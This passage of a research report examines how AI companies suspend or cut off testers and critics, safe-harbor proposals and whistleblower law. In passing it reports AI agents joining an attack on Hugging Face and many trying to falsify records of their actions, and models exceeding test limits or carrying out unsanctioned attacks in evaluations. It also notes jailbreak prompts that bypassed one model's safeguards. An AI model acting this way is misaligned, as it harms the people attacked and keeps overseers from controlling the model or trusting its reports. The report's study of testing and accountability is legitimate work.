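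### Tim Boucher and the nude images

Midjourney banned another critic a few weeks later. Tim Boucher, an independent AI researcher, was illustrating a book when the generator produced nudity he had not asked for, although Midjourney's rules allowed nothing stronger than "PG-13" content. The Debrief's *Whistleblower Who Exposed Midjourney’s Nude Image Generation Banned From Platform* reports that journalists easily reproduced the fault with Boucher's help. An article about the fault appeared on 1 February 2024. Boucher says Midjourney permanently deleted his account less than 24 hours later, according to the Daily Dot.

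Midjourney gave Boucher no reason. He wrote to its only email address to ask for a refund and for copies of his earlier pictures, which he owned under the company's policy, and cited Canadian privacy law to demand an explanation. He had heard nothing by the time The Debrief published its story, and the company did not answer the site's questions either. Longpre and colleagues had credited Midjourney with an appeals process, but it doesn't seem to have helped Boucher.

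Midjourney could cite a written rule against nudity. Its guidelines acknowledged that innocent requests would sometimes produce nude images and told users to delete them. Boucher's first images were accidental, but he then helped journalists make more on purpose. Midjourney had also banned people who made pictures of politicians in compromising situations to show how the tool could spread misinformation, so it may have been punishing anyone who tested its limits.

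When the Daily Dot tried a similar test after the ban, the fault was still there, so Midjourney had banned the person who reported the problem before fixing it. That looks bad, but a company can close an account in seconds and may need weeks to repair a filter.

### OpenAI's warnings over o1

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview and hid the model's chain of thought from users. When some users tried to get the model to reveal it, OpenAI emailed them a warning. In one email, quoted by Landymore in Futurism, OpenAI said that further violations "may result in loss of access to GPT-4o with Reasoning". Landymore took this as a sign of how far the company had moved from its original ideal of openness.

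The emails are weak evidence of retaliation because OpenAI reacted to what people had typed, not to anything they had published. Competitors could have used the chain of thought to train their own models, so OpenAI also had a commercial reason to keep it secret. The penalty in the quoted email was also fairly narrow, since users stood to lose access to the reasoning model but not necessarily their whole account.

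The policy was still bad for safety, because outside testers who wanted to study a model's chain of thought risked losing access to the model.

### Suspensions in 2025 and 2026

No suspension from these two years is as well documented as Southen's. Most of the known reports come from people who say the company made a mistake and who had not criticised it beforehand.

A security worker who writes as chasepd says in *How an erroneous ban led me to discover a thriving ecosystem* that Anthropic's automated systems mistook his ordinary work for a violation. He used Claude to review code and look for weaknesses in software. He lost access to the chatbot, the desktop program and the API, and he says Anthropic also blocked his phone number so that he could not open a new account. This is only his version of events, it is undated, and Anthropic may have seen something in his requests that he leaves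 out. But the story is plausible, because defenders and attackers ask many of the same questions about software.

OpenAI suspended many accounts by mistake, apparently in mid-2026, according to a customer's post on its forum, *Banned for no reason, terrible support*. The customer appealed immediately and received an automatic refusal. Later that day, OpenAI told people to wait and then restored the accounts of everyone who had not appealed. Support staff reportedly told the customer they could not overrule the refusal. If that is right, people who appealed immediately were unintentionally left worse off than those who did nothing.

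In the first half of 2026, Anthropic closed 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). About one appeal in nine succeeded. No AI Lockout, a website that tracks such bans, gives Anthropic's figures for an earlier period as 1.45 million bans, 52,000 appeals and 1,700 reversals, or about one success in 30. The higher success rate in 2026 may mean that Anthropic made more mistakes, or that it reviewed appeals more carefully.

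The totals cover all users, including people in countries where Anthropic does not offer its products, so they don't provide the base rate for testers. They do show that Anthropic has suspended millions of users, very few of whom can have been critics, and that it sometimes restores accounts. Anthropic does not say how many of the restored accounts belonged to researchers.

Testers have also had trouble on social media, where many of them share results. PiunikaWeb (2025) reported that Reddit had banned a ChatGPT jailbreaking forum without warning its members, and that X's new terms would expressly forbid "jailbreaking" from 15 January 2026. Some Reddit users suspected that the site was protecting its business with OpenAI, but they had no evidence. The change at X could matter more, because X belongs to the same group as xAI. Southen could still use X to tell people that he had lost his Midjourney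 account, but a tester who broke X's rule while studying Grok might lose access to both Grok and X.

### Method or publication?

One way to tell the two motives apart is to ask whether the company would also have suspended a customer who typed the same requests and told nobody, which would mean it objected to the researchers' method.

| Case | What the company probably acted on | Grade |
|---|---|---|
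| Southen's first suspension | Publication | Probable retaliation |
| Southen's later suspensions | Publication, or new accounts opened after a ban | Ambiguous |
| Boucher's ban | Publication, or breaking the rule on nudity | Ambiguous |
| Unnamed researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection | Unknown | Ambiguous |
| OpenAI's o1 warnings | Method | Ordinary conduct |
| chasepd's ban by Anthropic | Method | Ordinary conduct |

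Midjourney suspended Southen on the day he posted his results. But he had asked for images from named films, and the company's terms already mentioned infringement, so his posts might simply have alerted Midjourney to a breach.

However, Midjourney probably did not treat ordinary customers the same way. The model produced film frames so readily that many people must have been making them, some by accident. Marcus and Southen say other users repeated the experiments within days. Nobody outside Midjourney knows how many of these users it banned, but it could hardly have banned them all within hours and stayed in business. Unlike most of them, Southen had publicly embarrassed the company and given film studios evidence they could use against it. The grade is only narrowly "probable" because Midjourney might have had a rule against deliberate copying and enforced it more widely than anyone has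 reported.

Southen's later suspensions are harder to interpret. Many online services ban people who come back under a new account, so Midjourney could have closed these accounts even if he had published nothing more.

Boucher's case is close to probable retaliation. The ban came within a day of the article and only a few weeks after Southen's. But Boucher had knowingly helped produce images that a specific written rule prohibited. Evidence that Midjourney had tolerated other users who deliberately made nude images would raise the grade.

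### What a safe harbor would have to promise

In a full safe harbor, a company makes a legal promise not to sue testers and a technical promise not to suspend their accounts. Testers have so far lost accounts much more often than they have been sued, so the technical promise would help more of them.

The legal risk is real but harder to measure. Longpre and colleagues worried about two American laws. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets companies sue people who use a computer system without permission, and Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids breaking the digital locks on copyrighted works. The closest example is OpenAI's hacking claim against The New York Times, but the company made it only as a defence after the newspaper had sued.

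The 2024 paper proposes wording for both promises. The company would waive its rights under the two laws, set aside any terms that prohibited the research, and make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalise testers' accounts. It could not restrict research for going against its interests. In return, testers would report flaws promptly, avoid harming other users and keep the details secret for an agreed time, usually 90 days. This time limit would prevent a company from using the agreement to suppress a bad result permanently.

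Longpre and colleagues also outlined how a company might tell testers from criminals. Researchers would register their names, employers, research aims and dates in advance. If software then flagged an account, the company would check it against the register. A registered researcher who was still suspended could appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, and might get an answer within 30 days.

This scheme would suit university laboratories, but it would not have protected the two people Midjourney banned. Southen was an artist and Boucher was working on a book. Neither set out to test a model, so they could not have registered beforehand, and the scheme lets a company suspend anyone unregistered. A better version would also let people register after finding something by accident.

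### What companies have offered

In July 2023, several AI companies promised the White House that they would encourage outsiders to find and report flaws. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 calling for a safe harbor for this work. In February 2025, Klyman and colleagues reported that none of the seven companies in the 2024 study offered comprehensive protection.

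| Company | Protection described by February 2025 | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safe harbor for "model issues research" and some academic safety research | Unclear which work it covers |
| Anthropic | Rewards for jailbreaks that work widely in high-risk areas, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks | Covers one kind of flaw |
| Cohere | Permission to stress-test its models | No explicit legal promise; testers must report harmful outputs to Cohere |
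| Google | Legal protection for security research | Does not extend to safety flaws |
| Meta | Legal protection for security research | Meta alone decides who acted in good faith |
| Inflection and Midjourney | None found | |

Most of these protections were for security bugs, such as a flaw that lets a stranger into a user's account. They would not have covered a tester who showed that a model gives dangerous advice or copies films. OpenAI widened its safe harbor after reading a draft of the 2024 paper, and Anthropic started its jailbreak rewards after the paper came out, so public pressure probably had some effect. The companies may have changed their policies since.

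HackerOne, which runs programmes for organisations that invite outsiders to look for flaws, tried to set a common standard in January 2026 by announcing a safe harbor for AI research (HackerOne, 2026). Companies that adopt it agree not to sue good-faith testers, to exempt them from some restrictive terms, and to support them if a third party brings a claim. HackerOne's legal chief told CyberScoop that the safe harbor builds on the Justice Department's 2022 decision not to prosecute good-faith security research.

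The framework covers tests of a model's behaviour and of ways around its safeguards, which many earlier promises left out. HackerOne also says that companies should not decide on their own who acted in good faith, or withdraw protection afterwards. It lists *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, among the proposals behind the framework.

But the framework is voluntary, and HackerOne does not turn it on by default, although it does so for its older safe harbor for ordinary security research. Companies that adopt the framework also do not promise to keep a tester's account open. The exemption from restrictive terms might help someone argue against a suspension, but the company would not have to restore the account. HackerOne lists Anthropic as a customer, but that does not mean Anthropic has adopted the AI framework.

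### The refused copyright exemption

Researchers and other supporters of AI testing also asked the US Copyright Office, which reviews exemptions to Section 1201 every three years, for an exemption covering "trustworthiness" research. This includes looking for biased, sexually explicit or infringing outputs. The office announced on 25 October 2024 that it would not grant the exemption.

Shira Perlmutter, the head of the office, accepted that the subject was important. Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* reported her finding that the researchers' problems came from "third-party control of online platforms", not from Section 1201. She wrote that an exemption "would not ameliorate their concerns", in a passage Levy quoted for Bloomberg Law. She suggested that legislators or another agency might be better placed to act. The National Telecommunications and Information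 Administration, which advises on these reviews, had taken a different view.

IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reports that an official said the refusal was not a judgment on the research itself. Perlmutter's reasoning even supports part of the researchers' case. If companies deter testing mainly through their control of accounts, changing copyright law would not have kept Southen's account open, and only Midjourney or a law that constrained it could have done so.

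### Access for approved researchers

Some companies run programmes that vet researchers and give those they choose free credits or deeper access. Vetting makes most sense in cybersecurity and biology, where answering an honest question can be as dangerous as answering a malicious one. When Anthropic banned biology researchers in 2026, it also shared its findings with governments and other AI companies, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*. An honest biologist could avoid such a ban more easily if the company had approved the project first.

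The drawback is that the company chooses whom to approve. Longpre and colleagues reported a strong impression among researchers that knowing someone at OpenAI made it easier to get into its programmes, and that people without connections might never get a reply. They thought this was partly because companies had too few staff to read the applications.

Longpre and colleagues proposed that universities, public bodies or nonprofits approve researchers instead. The University of Michigan had already done something similar for researchers who wanted Meta's social-media data. Each organisation would answer for misuse by the people it approved, so it would have a reason to be careful. But Longpre and colleagues warned that a company could still shut out critical organisations by accepting only a few partners.

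## How often have AI companies openly withdrawn model access, and what does that show?

AI companies have seldom announced or confirmed cutting off a particular customer's or tester's access to a model. Of four well-known cases between 2024 and 2026, three involved a competitor or a business that a competitor was buying. In the fourth, OpenAI cut off a group of artists who were protesting against the company but had also just given the public access to an unreleased product.

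No organisation that evaluates models seems to have reported losing access for criticising a company. This should reassure critics only somewhat, because a company can exclude a tester without announcing it.

### Four open withdrawals

An access revocation is a company's decision to end a named person's or organization's use of its models. The table covers only revocations that the company announced or confirmed, so it excludes Midjourney's bans of individual testers. Others may exist, especially among small customers that the press doesn't cover.

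| Date | Company | Who lost access | Stated reason | Was the target a critic? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 November 2024 | OpenAI | All artists testing Sora, a video generator | It was looking into a leak of access | About 20 of them were |
| June 2025 | Anthropic | Windsurf, which makes a coding tool | Reports that OpenAI was buying Windsurf; limited computing capacity | No |
| 29 July 2025 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Breach of Anthropic's terms | Mainly a competitor |
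| 28 August 2026 (notice given) | OpenAI | Cursor, another coding tool | Doubt that its new owner, SpaceX, would obey OpenAI's terms | Cursor was not, but Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, was |

Anthropic also blocks access to its products from inside China, according to Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model*. This rule is based on location and applies whether or not a user has criticized the company.

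### Competitors and their acquisitions

Windsurf's customers could choose among several companies' models to help them write code. In its *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025), Windsurf said Anthropic had given it less than a week's notice before cutting nearly all the Claude 3 capacity Anthropic supplied directly. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, confirmed the main reason was Windsurf's reported sale to OpenAI. "I think it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI," he said, as quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). By 16 July, Windsurf's paying users had direct access to a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.

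Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude on 29 July, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Yanks OpenAI’s Access to Claude Model*. The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach* reported Anthropic's claim that OpenAI's technical staff had used Anthropic's coding tool before the launch of GPT-5, although Anthropic's terms prohibit customers from using Claude to develop competing products. OpenAI called its use of Claude "industry standard".

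Although Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, it said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations, according to The American Bazaar (2025). OpenAI had been comparing Claude with its own models on safety, coding and writing, so a complete cutoff could have stopped a competitor from finding faults in Claude. A company that wanted to avoid criticism would probably not have made that exception.

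The notice to Cursor is harder to judge, because Musk had spent years attacking OpenAI and had sued it. SpaceX, which by then owned xAI and X, agreed in June 2026 to buy Cursor's maker for $60 billion in shares and completed the purchase in August, as Shah and Kalia (2026) reported for Reuters. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), OpenAI proposed to stop supplying Cursor on 12 November and said it would not provide future models. It claimed that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service.

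If OpenAI describes those breaches fairly, they are a good commercial reason to end a contract, though also a convenient one for a company that has been fighting Musk in court. Anthropic cut off Windsurf, another coding tool, merely because a competitor was reportedly buying it. OpenAI, by contrast, waited until the sale of Cursor was complete and says it gave the longest notice its contract allowed. It also had only a limited time to cancel after the change of owner. A company with no grudge might well have done the same, so the best grade for the Cursor case is ordinary conduct. Evidence that OpenAI kept supplying other customers after competitors had bought them would weaken that conclusion.

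### The Sora protest

In autumn 2024, OpenAI was letting artists try Sora for free before its release. On 26 November, about 20 of them protested by giving the public access to it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI suspends access to Sora video generation tool after artists protest*. They posted a working connection to the model on Hugging Face, with an open letter to "corporate AI overlords".

The artists wrote that OpenAI had promised them a role as early testers, red teamers and creative partners. They felt it was really using them for "art washing", to persuade the world that Sora was a useful tool for artists. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI’s Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists*, reported that they also complained that OpenAI controlled and approved everything they made with it. They said they objected only to how OpenAI ran the programme, not to artists using AI.

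Quartz reported that about three hours after the leak, OpenAI removed access for every artist in the programme, not just the protesters. A spokesperson told Goldman that the company had "temporarily paused user access while we look into this". OpenAI said that hundreds of artists had helped shape Sora, that taking part was voluntary, and that it would keep supporting the artists through grants and events.

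The shutdown followed the criticism within hours, and OpenAI plainly knew about the letter. But by then strangers were making videos with an unreleased product and urging others to try it before OpenAI cut off access. OpenAI would almost certainly have done the same if an enthusiastic fan had leaked the access, so the shutdown was ordinary conduct.

OpenAI could perhaps have blocked only the leaked connection. Instead it also shut out hundreds of other artists, which might have turned some of them against the protesters. A more likely explanation is that OpenAI did not yet know how the connection worked or who else had shared theirs, and closing all access was the quickest way to stop the leak.

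The artists' protest would have been a much better test of OpenAI's tolerance if they had published only the letter, because retaliation would then have been the obvious explanation for removing them. If OpenAI readmitted the artists who had stayed quiet after the pause but kept out those who signed the letter without sharing their access, that would suggest punishment. Keeping out the people who leaked the tool would not suggest punishment, since few companies would trust them with another unreleased product.

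### Critics that kept their access

In the summer of 2026, three organisations produced findings that embarrassed an AI company or cost it money, and none seems to have lost model access as a result.

METR had the most to lose, because its work depends on access that companies choose to give. In August, two of its staff and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 700 of OpenAI's agents had taken part, and that many had looked for ways to falsify the records of what they did. OpenAI paid nothing for the work. It gave the investigators more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, but their inquiry did not cover earlier incidents during training or the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems.

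The Decoder reported that METR then publicly asked for much more, saying independent investigators should be able to run every model involved in an incident, interview staff and search the training data. OpenAI still signed its November agreement with METR, though political pressure may have left it little choice.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI in July. UK AISI (2026) reported that the models took actions beyond the limits of the test in 10 of 122 runs. It counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI (2026) replied that it looked forward to "continuing our collaboration together".

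This was a fairly mild test of OpenAI's tolerance, because most of the bad behaviour came from a competitor's model and AISI had made mistakes of its own, including giving the agents internet access without telling them exactly how they could use it. UK AISI's next finding, published on 28 September, reflected worse on OpenAI. In simulations, the company's newest model, GPT-6 Astra, carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than its earlier models had. OpenAI had therefore not stopped AISI from testing Astra, though it may have granted the access before the August report.

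OpenAI also said in August that it would review its approach to outside testing, including how it assesses requests for weaker safeguards or internet access. The review was a reasonable response to tests in which models had escaped their limits. But it could also lead OpenAI to tighten control over what outsiders may study. A tester who later received less access could not easily tell whether the reason was safety or resentment.

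Amazon's researchers probably did the most damage of the three. Soon after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, they found prompts that bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify weaknesses in software. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, phoned the US Treasury Secretary about the findings, according to *Investor and Informant* (2026). On 12 June, the government barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the order on 30 June. Anthropic was obeying the government (Martin, 2026, *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban*), so the suspension was not a revocation of the kind in the table.

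Few critics have harmed an AI company so much, and Anthropic thought the finding was minor. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that much weaker models could find the same weaknesses, and that every model Anthropic tested could reproduce the one attack Fable 5 had demonstrated. But Anthropic reviewed the evidence with Amazon and trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. It also began work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating jailbreaks, and invited other researchers to report any they found. Anthropic doesn't mention the people who found the flaw losing access.

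Amazon is not a typical critic, however. It had invested more than $8 billion in Anthropic and was its main supplier of cloud computing. Anthropic could not have punished Amazon's researchers without endangering a relationship its business depended on. AISI belongs to a government, and METR is among the best-known independent evaluators. A doctoral student who publishes an equally unwelcome result has none of this protection, so these three cases are a poor guide to how a company would treat that student.

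### What a clean record could prove

Suppose that 30 testers (an invented number) have publicly criticised the companies whose models they use, and none has lost access afterwards. This example illustrates how much reassurance such a record could give.

Let *p* be the chance that a company revokes access after any one criticism. If the 30 cases are independent, the chance of no revocations at all is (1 − p)^30. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

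(1 − p)^30 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

The upper bound on the rate is therefore about 10%. If the true rate were higher, a clean record of this length would occur less than one time in 20. The common shortcut of dividing three by the number of cases gives exactly 10% here.

This assumes that the public hears about every revocation. If only one in four becomes public, the chance that a criticism leads to a revocation anyone can see is p/4:

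(1 − p/4)^30 = 0.05

p = 4 × 0.095 ≈ 0.38

The same clean record now rules out only rates above roughly 40%.

The sum depends on several further assumptions:

- Every tester had access that a company could take away.
- Enough time has passed for the company to react.
- The chance of a revocation is the same in every case.
- One company's decision about one critic does not affect the other cases.

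The last of these is probably the least realistic. METR and AISI both reported on OpenAI's models in August 2026, when the company was already under scrutiny and had the same reasons to tolerate both, so counting the two reports as independent tests exaggerates the evidence. If the 30 criticisms amounted to only 10 independent ones, the bounds would be much higher.

| Independent criticisms with no known revocation | Every revocation becomes public | One in four becomes public |
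|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% | About 38% |
| 10 | About 26% | No upper limit |

The bottom right cell has no limit because even if a company revoked access after every criticism, all 10 revocations could stay secret. If each has a 75% chance of staying secret, the chance that all 10 do is 0.75^10, or about 6%, which is above the 5% cut-off.

The 9.5% figure is an upper bound, and the true rate could be close to zero. We would expect a clean record if companies never punished testers. But a 9.5% risk per report would add up for someone who makes a career of testing models. After five critical reports, a researcher would have about a 39% chance of having lost access at least once.

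A single known revocation among the 30 would also raise the first bound from about 10% to about 15%. Including individual testers would add at least one, because Midjourney suspended Southen on the day he published his film stills. Evaluation organisations have fewer known revocations, but they are a smaller and better-connected group of critics.

### Exclusion without an announcement

A company can drop a tester quietly by letting a contract lapse or not inviting them to test its next model. The resulting gap in access is hard to interpret, as METR's early history shows. In *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, Stein-Perlman (2024) wrote that METR had tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before their release in the first half of 2023, but seemed to have had no special access since. Nothing suggests that the companies were punishing METR. Companies may also limit access because supporting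 outside testers takes engineers' time and early access increases the risk of leaks. METR later helped evaluate GPT-5, and OpenAI says it gave evaluators early versions of the model. But if METR had published a harsh report in the summer of 2023, an outsider would have seen the same gap and might have called it retaliation.

Even testers who are invited back may get less useful access than before. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write that outside evaluators often get limited access and information, and little time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but does not define it, so a tester who gets three days instead of ten, or waits a week for an answer to a technical question, can't show that the company has broken any standard. Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps* also notes that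 there is no common framework for granting or revoking access.

The company may also set each tester's limits separately. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes one developer that agrees a quota with each partner, such as a maximum number of requests per minute. This makes sense because an automated test may need thousands of times more requests than a person typing by hand. But it also means that a company could cut a critic's quota without changing a general policy or giving anyone else a reason to notice.

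A hidden restriction could be even harder to detect. In June 2026, Anthropic abandoned a policy that secretly limited how well Fable 5 could be used for AI research, as Goldman (2026) reported a day after the model's release. There is no sign that Anthropic aimed the policy at critics. But a researcher who doesn't know about such a limit can't complain about it, and might conclude that the model is weak.

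**Confidentiality terms** can keep criticism from the public even when the tester keeps full access. At the developer described by the Future of Life Institute, outside testers choose their own methods and hand over their data, but the company's staff rate how serious the results are and write the reports. METR and Redwood wrote their own report on the Hugging Face attack, though OpenAI could remove any non-public information. OpenAI also suggested changes, and the investigators edited the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response. They said OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from redactions they pointed out. Such editing can make a report more accurate, but it can also make it gentler, especially if the writers hope the company will invite them back.

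A company can also reduce what testers learn by disciplining the employees who talk to them. OpenAI dismissed Korbak, who had worked with METR. METR kept its formal access afterward, but other employees may now be more careful about what they tell it.

The count also omits people who never published their criticism. A researcher who drops a finding for fear of losing an account, a risk that Longpre and colleagues warned about, would not be among the 30 critics. If the testers who feel most vulnerable stay silent, those who publish will disproportionately be the people companies are least likely to punish. A low rate among them would understate the risk to the others.

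Some of these quiet changes must have ordinary explanations, and perhaps nearly all do. A company's testing needs change from one model to the next, and a tester may lose an invitation because another group does the same work better. Finding out whether criticism matters would require comparing critics with similar testers who had published favourable results. The companies know whom they considered and invited, but outsiders mostly do not.

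### Why companies might keep their critics

Rarity could also mean what it appears to mean. AI companies have good reasons not to punish evaluators, even when they resent them.

A company needs outside testers whom other people believe. Customers and governments have little reason to trust a safety claim checked only by the company itself or by a group known never to find anything wrong. A favourable result is more convincing when it comes from a tester who has criticised the company before. OpenAI would gain little from METR's approval if everyone knew it had removed METR's more critical colleagues.

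Testers can also find dangerous flaws before customers or criminals do. Anthropic disagreed with Amazon about how serious the Fable 5 bypass was, but still used the report to improve its safeguards. Shutting out the researchers would not have fixed the flaw, and might have encouraged the next person to find one to publish it without telling Anthropic first.

Open punishment also attracts attention. If OpenAI expelled METR after a bad report, journalists would write about the expulsion and many more people would read the report. METR could continue testing competitors' models and tell the public why OpenAI's were missing. Even a revocation with a commercial explanation can annoy people the company wants to please. The software developer Manton Reece (2026) thought OpenAI's decision on Cursor "sort of makes sense" given its history with Musk, but predicted that it would "burn some goodwill"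 with developers.

These incentives protect some testers much better than others. A company gains credibility from working with METR or AISI, and would face awkward questions if either disappeared from its list of evaluators. It gains almost nothing from an unknown researcher's approval, and few people would notice if that researcher's account stopped working. Midjourney's bans of Southen and Boucher fit this pattern, since both were individuals with no formal relationship with the company. Fear of bad publicity may also lead a company to punish a critic less visibly, such as by leaving them out of the next round of testing.

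## What protects critics from retaliation?

American law protects an AI company's current employees better than its former ones, and gives outside testers almost no protection. Even employees are protected mainly when they report to the government or a manager, and seldom when they tell the public. Nonprofits and journalists have some defences against lawsuits, but usually need a lawyer to use them.

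### California's law for AI staff

California has long barred employers from punishing an employee for reporting a suspected violation of the law to a government agency or to someone in the company who can deal with it. SB 53, the AI safety law that Encode campaigned for, took effect on 1 January 2026 and extended this protection in two ways, which the Institute for Law & AI explains in *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*.

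SB 53 created new duties for AI developers, so employees have more breaches to report. Developers of the most powerful models must tell the state about serious safety incidents, usually within 15 days. Large developers must follow a published plan for managing catastrophic risks and must not make materially false statements about those risks. Any employee who reasonably believes that the company has misled the public about these risks is now protected when telling the state attorney general.

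Some employees can also report a danger that breaks no law. They must be "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", and the danger must come from what the law calls a catastrophic risk. That means a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A model must contribute to it in one of three ways:

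- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

SB 53 sets a high threshold. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) imagine an OpenAI employee who foresaw the attack on Hugging Face and warned the government. An autonomous cyberattack is a kind of danger SB 53 covers, but the employee would also have needed good reason to expect more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and few people could have shown that in advance.

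It is also unclear who counts as responsible for these risks. The term could cover everyone who works on information security or only a few members of a safety team, and a court may have to decide. According to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025), late amendments narrowed the group. It excludes contractors, whom AI companies often hire to test models, and outside evaluators such as METR.

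An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. As in *Murray v. UBS*, once the employee shows that the report contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove that it would have dismissed them anyway. A court can order the company to stop retaliating and, if it does, can also award legal fees, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. The state's own fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, compared with $1 million for other breaches of SB 53. A developer counts as large at $500 million in annual revenue, and $10,000 is only 0.002% of that, so a lawsuit for damages is a much stronger deterrent.

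Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for these reports. They have to update the employee every month and summarise the reports for directors every quarter. But nothing expressly forbids a company from trying to identify who made a report, which may be easy if only a dozen people knew about the problem. Employees can use the channel if they act in good faith, but they need "reasonable cause" to be protected from retaliation. Someone who was sincere but had weak evidence could therefore use the channel properly, be identified, and have no claim under SB 53 if the company retaliated.

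These limits matter for the dismissals at OpenAI in October 2026. If California law governs Tomek Korbak's contract, his internal complaint about METR's access might count as a protected report, but only if he reasonably believed that restricting METR was illegal or created a catastrophic danger. What he told METR would not count, because METR is not a government body. Devin Kim can't rely on SB 53 in his case against xAI, because the company dismissed him before the law took effect.

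### Staff elsewhere

New York's general whistleblower law, section 740 of its Labor Law, is broader than California's. It covers current and former employees and many independent contractors, and protects reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, even if the danger is to only one person and nobody has broken a law. Illinois has had a similar standard for employees since 2025.

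New York, Illinois and California have enacted laws on the most powerful models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to disclose their safety measures and report incidents promptly. Staff will then be able to report violations of those duties under section 740, and Illinois's SB 315 should have the same effect there. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, has invited AI workers to report unsafe or illegal conduct through a confidential portal, according to Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push*. California's SB 53 doesn't guarantee confidentiality to people who go to the state's attorney general.

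**Securities law** applies across the country, but only to certain subjects. The SEC's rule against obstructing reports to its staff, Rule 21F-17, applies to private companies as well as listed ones. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 over separation agreements that made employees give up whistleblower awards. An AI researcher could use the rule to report that a company had misled investors about safety, but a dangerous model is not in itself a securities violation. The federal law behind the rule protects people from retaliation only if they have reported to the SEC, so it does not cover an employee who tells only a manager.

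The European Union's Whistleblower Directive offers the widest protection of these laws. It has covered breaches of the EU's AI Act since August 2026. It protects contractors, former staff and job applicants, as well as relatives who might suffer retaliation at work. It can also protect people who go to the press, but normally only if they first reported to the authorities and received no adequate response within three months, or six in some cases. They can go public immediately if they have good reason to think the public is in imminent danger or the authorities would not act. The employer has to prove that any later penalty was unrelated to the disclosure.

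But the directive covers only breaches of EU law that someone learned about through their work, and each member state sets its own penalties. It would help an engineer in OpenAI's Dublin office much more than one in San Francisco.

| Law | Who is protected | What they can report | To the press? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's general law | Employees | Breaches of the law | No |
| SB 53 | Employees responsible for safety risks | Catastrophic risks | No |
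| New York's section 740 | Current and former employees, many contractors | Breaches of the law and dangers to the public | No |
| SEC rule | Anyone | Securities violations | No |
| EU directive | Workers of nearly every kind, and their relatives | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | Sometimes |

### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with co-sponsors from both parties. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors nationwide, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). They could report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security without having to identify a broken law. Sayidali and colleagues, who want stronger protections, point out that federal employees have had this standard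 for decades and that courts have not read it as requiring a catastrophe.

Under the bill, someone who suffered retaliation could seek reinstatement, back pay and damages, and would have six years to file a claim. The company could not use a contract to force the dispute into private arbitration. The bill would not help an outside tester who had never worked for the company.

The bill has not become law. In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, and it was still pending on 5 November. He and Senator Chris Coons had also offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The Senate failed to open debate on the defence bill in July because of a dispute about Iran and military funding, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. Lawmakers were still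 negotiating its final contents on 1 December, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

If neither route succeeds by early January, the bill will lapse and someone will have to reintroduce it in a Congress where Democrats control both houses. But the text of the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* lists three Republican sponsors (Grassley, Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley) and three Democratic ones (Coons, Amy Klobuchar and Brian Schatz), so the change of majority would not necessarily end its chances.

 

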